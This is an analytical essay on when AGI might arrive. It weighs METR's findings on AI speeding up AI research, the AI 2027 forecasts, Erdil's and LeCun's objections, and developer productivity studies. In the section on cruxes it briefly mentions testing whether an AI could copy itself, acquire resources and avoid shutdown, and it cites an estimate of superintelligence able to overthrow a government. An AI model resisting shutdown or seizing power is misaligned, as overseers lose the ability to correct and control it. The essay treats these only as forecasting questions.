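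Tom Davidson, who studies how AI progress could accelerate itself, describes the feedback loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable models do more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than expected. They also count against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, since progress has already doubled in speed, mostly because of extra labour. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson therefore now considers early automation of AI research much more likely than before, but an intelligence explosion afterwards only moderately more likely.

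Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extrapolating staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's findings, the median estimate was February 2027. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

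Patel also cites METR's report, but argues mainly from AI's progress in mathematics. AI has improved very quickly in fields where a computer can check the answers, and he expects the same in AI research. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made dated predictions that can be checked against real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this to about 75% in July. In August the project gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it ran at 60%.

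This is a good record for such an aggressive scenario, but it is self-graded, and the score depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75 to 84%. The scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

The scenario's biggest miss in August was its forecast of public attention to AI. But its forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research, which matters most to the argument, also scored much lower than most of the others. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's report to mean that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. This large reversal may reflect a real jump in AI's usefulness, but it also shows how poorly forecasters had been able to measure that usefulness.

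### Judgement and untidy work

One objection is that success at coding may not carry over to other work. Coding suits AI unusually well because a company can test programs automatically and train its models on the results. It can't check a choice of research direction as quickly. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that led Epoch's index of capabilities.

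The forecasters can reply that they expect AI to automate AI research first and then find ways to learn other skills, not that coding skill will turn directly into every other skill. Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving too. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas would work. Those tasks also had checkable answers, so the results don't settle the matter. Tadepalli points out that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who think that AI will stall after that, for lack of data from other fields, have no reason to change their minds because of the report.

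Another complaint, made in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Real software work involves vague instructions, large existing programs and colleagues with their own preferences. Suppose AI's time horizon on such work is only a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. If both horizons double every four months, this constant gap equals 3.3 doublings and delays the forecast by only about 13 months. The objection is much more serious if the gap is growing, and testing AI only on tidy tasks cannot show whether it is.

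### Company forecasts and Redwood's reply

Leaders of AI companies benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon, because such predictions help attract investors and staff. Some company researchers expect AI research to be automated even sooner than the AI Futures Project does, and the project treats their views as only weak evidence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Patel do not run AI companies, so the case for AGI within a few years does not depend on trusting people who do.

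Anthropic has also been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had already sped up its work. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a doubling and called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An interest in making AGI seem close does not explain this caution, since a company that wanted to exaggerate would have published the higher figure.

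Anthropic's date for AGI is harder to defend. In March 2025 it told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had made the same prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction testable by setting out what would have to happen first. For the prediction to come true, time horizons would have to double in less than a month, even before AI had doubled the speed of AI research. At that rate they would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Greenblatt expected them to double every five and a half months or so, or grow about 4.5-fold a year.

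Greenblatt is not a sceptic about fast progress, and Kokotajlo gives weight to his estimates. Growth in the following year was faster than Greenblatt had expected, at about one doubling every four months, but much slower than one a month. Amodei's deadline of early 2027 has not quite passed, but models that cannot yet meet Epoch's standard for its own employees are unlikely to match Nobel laureates in most fields by then.

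## The case that AGI is a decade or more away

People who think AGI is a decade or more away have separate reasons. Ege Erdil thinks AI still lacks many human abilities, research needs experiments as well as thought, and growth in computing power has to slow. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks present methods lack something essential. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions take up new technology slowly, however capable it is.

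These arguments are about delays to different milestones. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and a good argument about one may not apply to the others.

| Argument | What it delays | What could still come soon |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil: missing abilities, experiments, computing power | Full automation of remote work | AI that does most coding and speeds up AI research severalfold |
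| LeCun: a missing method | Human-level AI of any kind | Superb results in mathematics and coding, or the missing method itself |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: slow spread | Economic and social change | AI that meets most definitions of AGI |

None of the AGI milestones defined earlier requires AI to be widely used, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be entirely right about the economy even if AGI arrived in 2028.

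### Abilities that AI still lacks

The case for AGI within a few years rests on extending trends, but Erdil (2025) asked in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* which trend to extend. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work. Models seem to be getting cleverer, but that doesn't help much because nobody knows how clever they need to be to do that work.

Erdil chose revenue as his measure. Labour earns about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Allowing for countries with fewer such jobs, he estimated that remote work is worth about $20 trillion a year worldwide. He then calculated how long the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would take to reach that figure. It would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing exponentially, but centuries if it kept growing by the same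 amount each quarter, as it roughly had since early 2023.

Erdil thought an estimate of centuries was much too pessimistic, but he did expect a slowdown. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice more since 2000. Even a mild slowdown makes a big difference. Eight doublings take eight years at one a year, but more than sixteen if the first takes a year and each one after that takes 20% longer than the last. Erdil's median was about 20 years, half of what he had given for nearly the same milestone in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Cotra.

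The slowdown had not obviously begun by mid-2026, when the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, described the companies that produce AI models as growing extremely fast. Revenue is also a poor guide to when AI will automate AI research, the milestone Kokotajlo cares about most, because that could happen inside an AI company before AI earned much money anywhere else.

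Erdil's other reason for thinking that much is missing is Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Evolution has had a very long time to make human brains efficient at seeing, moving and handling messy situations, and no time to make them efficient at arithmetic. In 2025 Erdil estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that AI agents had just begun to do. He expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to keep shrinking as it takes on more human work.

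So Erdil expects that automating all remote work will take an enormous number of chips. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. At his rough estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a human brain, that equals about four million brains, compared with a world population of eight billion. He calculated that if chips kept getting cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would in 20 years buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

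A limit of four million brains could delay the full automation of remote work by many years, because the world has far more remote workers than that. It might barely affect the automation of AI research, because an AI company's research staff is far smaller.

Some people who expect AGI soon agree with Erdil about how much is missing. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He expects progress in AI research to fix this, so which of them is right depends on whether AI can speed up research as much as Patel thinks.

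### Experiments, data and money

In the November debate, Erdil told Patel that he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that needs no additional chips and might produce ten years of progress in six months.

Erdil doubts this because research needs more than thought. Suppose a project takes eight months of thinking and coding and four months of waiting for experiments to run. AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would cut the project from twelve months to four, a threefold speed-up, and faster thinking could not shorten it further. Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speed-up, so the experiments would also have to take less time.

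Erdil thinks that most important software advances take a lot of computing power to discover and work only at large scale, which would limit how far cleverer researchers could get with fewer or smaller experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses two examples, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (which runs only part of a model at a time). If the next big idea is like these, automated researchers limited to small experiments could test it and see no benefit.

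Erdil also expects a shortage of real-world data to hold AI back. Patel answers with a study he helped to fund, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and learned to generate useful synthetic data, so the result supports Erdil less than it seems to. AI researchers do this filtering and generation without being experts in anything else, so AI that could replace them could do it too. This answer is good for text but less convincing for work that leaves few written traces.

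METR's findings at Anthropic have weakened Erdil's argument but not refuted it, since a speed-up of about 1.7x is below the threefold ceiling in the example above. Erdil himself called his arguments "not very strong" in 2025. He gave a roughly 10% chance that, within a decade, software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in the number of chips. His November 2026 forecast, mentioned earlier, was at least as high and covered only the next three years.

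If experiments are the bottleneck, companies can run more of them by buying more chips, but only as long as they can fund the purchases. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that building AI data centres, including their chips and power supply, will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.6% of US GDP a year, a larger share than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications. Three more doublings would take it to 29%, so spending cannot keep doubling for long unless AI makes the whole economy much larger.

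Erdil expects broad automation to eventually raise output, which will pay for more chips and more automation, and he finds explosive economic growth quite plausible. But this feedback loop can start only after AI has automated much of the economy, so it does little to bring forward the arrival of AGI.

The financial limit is a weak objection to Kokotajlo's forecast, because he expects AI to take over AI research before companies reach that limit. It is a stronger objection to forecasts that need computing power to keep growing at its present rate well into the 2030s.

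### What LeCun said would fail

LeCun objects to language models themselves. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and he has argued for years that this cannot lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system also needs a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, based on about 16,000 waking hours at 20 million bytes a second. He put this at fifty times the amount of data in the text used to train the largest language models.

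He also named things that language models would never do. In a 2022 interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves along when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Within about a year, language models were able to answer such questions.

In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical argument that long answers were bound to go wrong. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from them. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

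(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even if each line counted as only one token, LeCun's formula would require an error rate below about 1 in 110,000 to give an even chance of writing the short version correctly.

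The formula fails here because Claude could recover from its errors. When Lean rejected a faulty step, Claude could try again. LeCun's defenders could reply that search and checking are part of what he said was missing, and that a language model with a proof checker is no longer the system he criticised. That is fair, but engineers added these parts without giving up language models, which he had thought a dead end. In subjects without a checker like Lean, errors may still build up as he described.

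LeCun's doubts about the physical world and about learning have held up better. Patel agrees that people master an unfamiliar video game far faster than AI does. But Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If that happens, AI will overcome much of what LeCun said it lacked well before the date Erdil gives for full automation.

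Even if LeCun is right that a method is missing, AGI need not be far away, because someone could find the method next year. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to build systems based on world models, and he has suggested that human-level AI might take about a decade if such research goes well. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find the missing method. He thinks that once AI had taken over AI research, it would fairly quickly stop needing far more data than people do. Patel points out that one discovery can also have many uses. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images and much else.

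### How slowly technologies spread

In an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable but expect its economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity did. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work to match, which took about forty years. Similarly, companies have to turn AI models into reliable products, and their customers have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

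Narayanan defended this view against Kokotajlo in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). In the Limitless Podcast's summary, he sees AI as powerful but controllable, and slow to reshape society.

Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion reply that the history of electricity is a poor guide, because electric motors could not redesign factories. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI directs the construction of robot factories in special economic zones where governments have removed most of the usual rules. This could shorten the delay greatly, but only if governments agreed to such zones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for AI that still needs people to approve and organise what it does, as all AI so far does.

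### Programmers with and without AI

AI has spread fastest in programming, so programming is a good place to look for the gap between what AI can do and what people gain from it. A randomised trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR. The developers worked on large public software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. The tasks took two hours on average. Developers who used AI mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7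 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, with its expert developers and high standards, so they warned against applying the result to other work or later models. The finding about AI's usefulness is now out of date, but the finding that people can misjudge their own speed by so much still matters for surveys of how much AI speeds up coding.

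METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
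| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the new intervals include no effect, but METR thinks these figures are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

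Holding back tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. It saves 26% of the time across all ten, but if the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

METR concluded that its results were only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and began to redesign the study. The way the trial failed also counts against the slow-spread argument, at least for programming, because many developers would not work without AI less than a year after it had been slowing their peers down.

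### From written code to released software

A programmer who works faster may not deliver more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They studied autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The combined effects were as follows:

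| Measure of output | After adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. From the data they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for people's time. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, the formula is

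output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work that AI multiplies and H is the human effort that follows, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even if A became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. Once AI has made code plentiful, more code adds almost nothing unless people can also review and release software faster.

This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although it is not a randomised experiment. People may adopt AI tools just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this by matching on twelve weeks of earlier activity and running the same test on coding tools without AI. They could not observe software that companies use only internally, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in AI research.

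They also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't show which.

The human bottleneck need not last. Agents already write whole pull requests, and if AI becomes good enough at reviewing them, H in the formula will rise too. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to look for the stages where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help.

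### AI in the US output figures

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated in November that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. The investment is vast, but most of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to GDP. The effect was about 0.6% when the accompanying stock market boom was included. Both estimates come from simulations on a single model of the economy, the one the Federal Reserve uses.

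These figures measure how spending on AI affects demand and leave out any gain from using it. Furman offers only a judgement about that gain, that the signs of higher productivity are "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues similarly found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in US productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI.

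Weak economic statistics are normal early in a technology's spread. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that productivity figures were sluggish despite heavy investment in computers, and a boom driven by information technology followed in the 1990s. Experts can miss such a boom even while it is happening. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

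Those who expect AGI soon can fairly use this history to explain why AI has barely affected output figures so far. But the delay of about a decade between investment and results is also roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. The history supports their view of the economy, but it is no reason to think that AI itself will improve slowly.

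## Where the two sides part, and what evidence would tell them apart

Kokotajlo and Erdil know each other's arguments well and still disagree. Researchers have twice tested whether months of organised discussion narrows disagreements like theirs. Both studies were mainly about the danger AI poses to humanity, with dates as a side question, so they are only indirect evidence about timelines.

### Two attempts at persuasion

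In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and specialists worked in teams for four months and could win prizes for good written arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group had changed the other's views much.

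They add that this would be puzzling if the participants had all applied Bayes's rule methodically. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by Robert Aumann that explains why. If rational people start with the same priors, and the probability each now assigns to a claim is common knowledge among them, those probabilities must be equal. If people's forecasts are common knowledge and still differ, they must have started with different priors or not be reasoning as the theorem requires.

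Karger and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody expects to be embarrassed by a forecast for 2100. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. They may be right, but different priors could also produce a lasting gap without anyone reasoning badly.

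Critics of the tournament suggested that its participants had spent too little time on AI or had not understood the other side. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse).

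The project lasted eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for possible cruxes. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, give these medians:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
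|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

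Even the small fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4.

The two groups nearly agreed that very capable AI would exist by 2100, but their dates for when it would displace humans differed by 405 years. They disagreed about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which nobody has observed. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived.

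Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The one expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux, although arguments about timelines usually cite it.

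The organisers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so other people might converge more. But opponents in other fields do not reliably change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of surveyed researchers said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Evidence that both sides expected

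Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Bayes's rule helps explain why such questions are rare. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Evidence that is about equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio near 1 and can hardly change anyone's view.

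Ana puts the chance of AGI before 2035 at 30%, and Ben puts it at 5%. Suppose a new model sets a record in coding. Both think such a record had a 90% chance of appearing by now if AGI is coming before 2035 and a 75% chance if it is not. The record is 1.2 times as likely in the first case, so each of them multiplies their odds by 1.2. Ana's odds were 0.30/0.70, so her probability rises to 34%. Ben's rises to 6%.

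Now suppose the two sides agree on a much more informative test, with a 60% chance of success if AGI is coming before 2035 and a 6% chance if it is not, so that a success has a likelihood ratio of 10.

| What they observe | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| The coding record (ratio 1.2) | 34% | 6% | 28 points |
| A pass on the sharp test (ratio 10) | 81% | 34% | 47 points |
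| Passes on two independent sharp tests | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
| A failure on the sharp test | 15% | 2% | 13 points |

The record moves Ana's and Ben's forecasts slightly earlier and slightly further apart. After one pass on the sharp test, both change their minds a great deal, but the gap nearly doubles because Ben started so low. Only a second pass brings them together. Before the first test, Ana should expect it to close about a sixth of the gap on average, and Ben about a third. So a crux that closes only 5% of the gap is disappointing, but even an excellent one would leave most of it.

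The example assumes that Ana and Ben agree about the two likelihoods. Real forecasters often disagree about them, so the same news can move their forecasts in opposite directions. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, 15% of those who answered both times raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Some of these changes were probably noise, since people rarely give the same answer twice.

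Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree most about whether an intelligence explosion will happen before 2029, but even that outcome would be only modest evidence about whose view of AI is better. Kokotajlo gives it a chance of at least 50%, and Erdil gives it about 20%. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 80/50, or 1.6, in Erdil's favour, so someone who had trusted both views equally would then give Erdil's a probability of 62%. If it does happen, the ratio is 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour, but by then the date would no longer be in doubt.

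### Why the dates spread so widely

The coding uplift model described earlier shows how forecasters who agree on almost everything can arrive at very different dates. With Kokotajlo's August 2026 inputs, 4.25 doublings remained before an Automated Coder. The waiting time is 4.25 multiplied by the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.4 | 21 months | May 2028 |
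| 12 months | 1 | 51 months | November 2030 |
| 36 months | 0.33 | 153 months | May 2039 |

A forecaster can estimate the wait for AGI by dividing the remaining distance by the rate of progress, and uncertainty about that rate produces a long tail of late dates. Suppose the forecaster expects one doubling a year, give or take 0.6, which gives a central wait of 51 months. At 1.6 doublings a year the wait is 32 months, 19 months shorter, while at 0.4 it is about 128 months, 77 months longer. The long tail of high climate sensitivities comes from the same arithmetic, with 1 − f in place of the rate, where f is the feedback factor.

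Recent estimates of the doubling time are about 3.5 to 5 months, much shorter than 12 or 36. But a forecaster can accept the present speed and still expect a late date if later doublings take longer. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each one after that takes twice as long as the one before. The 4.25 doublings then take 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 20 = 95 months (the last 20 is a quarter of 80), which puts the Automated Coder in July 2034.

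Someone who expects steady growth and someone who expects this slowdown predict the same thing for the first five months. The first expects AI to speed up programmers by a factor of 5 after ten months, and the second expects a factor of 3.8. Estimates of the present factor have ranged from 1.04 to 4, so nobody could reliably tell 5 from 3.8. If the next five months go faster than both expected, both will move their dates earlier but still disagree about whether a slowdown is coming.

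Better tests must examine the possible causes of such a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues divide the dispute into questions about the limits of current methods, how fast AI's capabilities grow, and how fast AI transforms society. The next three subsections roughly follow this division.

Writing the tests down beforehand helps. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved famous mathematical problems. He complains that sceptics now respond to each such result by saying nobody ever doubted it, and then name something else AI has yet to do. People who expect AGI soon can do much the same by postponing a failed date a year at a time.

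### Whether skill at coding and mathematics carries over

Both sides expect AI to keep improving at coding and mathematics, so new records there are only weak evidence for either side. They disagree about whether AI will soon become as good at work whose results are hard to check.

The journalists Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, list four things that would have to be true if AI were about to start improving itself without human help. One is that AI writes better code, and writes it faster, every few months, which Erdil could easily accept. A more useful test is whether AI moves from narrow tasks, such as fixing a given bug, to open-ended ones, such as finding out why a messy software upgrade failed and repairing it without an engineer. The other two are that engineers hand over more of their work without any loss of quality, and that researchers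 at the leading companies rate AI's work above that of the best human coders.

Erdil already expects AI to succeed at video games and at folding laundry in 2027, so success at either would not count against him. How much practice AI needs is more revealing, because Kokotajlo expects that amount to fall quickly once AI does the research. In reply to his critics, Patel suggested measuring how quickly an AI masters a game it has never seen.

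One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in making AGI lies in defining a measure that AI can improve on without gaming it. Patel replied that such general measures already exist. Patel added that researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models became useful in many other fields. That history is good evidence that skills learned in one field can transfer to others, but it doesn't show that they transfer far enough for AGI.

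If by the end of 2028 a new model can learn an unfamiliar game or office job about as quickly as a person, without developers having built training tasks for it, that would be strong evidence against the view that AI's strengths will remain narrow. If AI is doing most AI research by then but each new kind of work still needs its own large set of training tasks, Kokotajlo and Patel will have been wrong about how progress spreads.

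A harder test is whether AI can choose a good question. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) spoke to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and two other researchers, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Zhang's (张) Chinese account of the conversation, reports that O'Neill distinguished research with a clear target from open-ended science, where nobody can state the target beforehand. O'Neill's example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next word of ordinary text, a choice that did not come from any optimisation process.

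Proving the Riemann hypothesis had a clear target, so even that success is little evidence about open-ended science. It would be much stronger evidence if an AI proposed a new way to train models that researchers had overlooked and then widely adopted. Schulman was more optimistic than O'Neill's distinction might suggest. He thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all computer-based cognitive work in three or four years, though he expected people to keep deciding what they want from it.

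### Whether experiments hold back AI-run research

In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI-run research could speed up enormously without more chips. Evidence that researchers have become more productive will not settle this. In Zhang's account, all three of Patel's guests found it fairly credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. The project in the earlier example needs eight months of thinking and coding and four months of waiting for experiments. If the thinking and coding go ten times as fast, they take 0.8 months, and the project takes 4.8 months instead of 12. Researchers are ten times as productive at their own part of the work, but research moves only 2.5 times as fast. Erdil could therefore accept that a tenfold gain is coming without changing his other views.

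The share of research that AI carries out has a similar weakness as evidence. Sarma and colleagues say that the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revising if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it had substantially automated more than half of AI research. But suppose AI instantly did half of the eight months' work in the project. The project would still take eight months instead of twelve, so research would move only 1.5 times as fast. Passing either threshold would refute the view that AI cannot do such work at all, but Erdil doesn't hold that view.

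A better measure is how fast AI improves at a company where AI does nearly all the research, compared with how fast the company's computing power grows. If progress ran at ten times its old pace for six months while the company's stock of chips barely changed, experiments would clearly not be the bottleneck that Erdil describes. If models were still improving only two or three times as fast as before after a year of fully automated research, that would be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast of an explosion. Outsiders could judge only if companies disclosed how much computing power they use for experiments, and Anthropic removed most of the relevant evidence from METR's report.

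AI-run research could also stall if the AI loses direction. Millidge told Patel's audience that AI would have to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set a new goal without going off course. Researchers could test this well before full automation by putting AI in charge of a research programme and recording how long it runs before someone has to correct its direction. If that period grows from days to many months by 2028, this worry will be much weaker. O'Neill suspects that further progress may need a new basic design that today's AI can't invent. In that case, the research would continue but produce less and less.

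The absence of an explosion will only slowly become strong evidence against anyone's forecast. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. If November 2027 passes without it, that will favour a 5% forecast over his by a ratio of only 95/67, or about 1.4. Three such years in a row would be stronger evidence, provided that companies had not slowed down.

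### How fast organisations adopt AI

Disagreement about adoption affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive less than forecasts of what happens afterwards. Adoption can still affect the arrival date indirectly, because sales of AI pay for chips.

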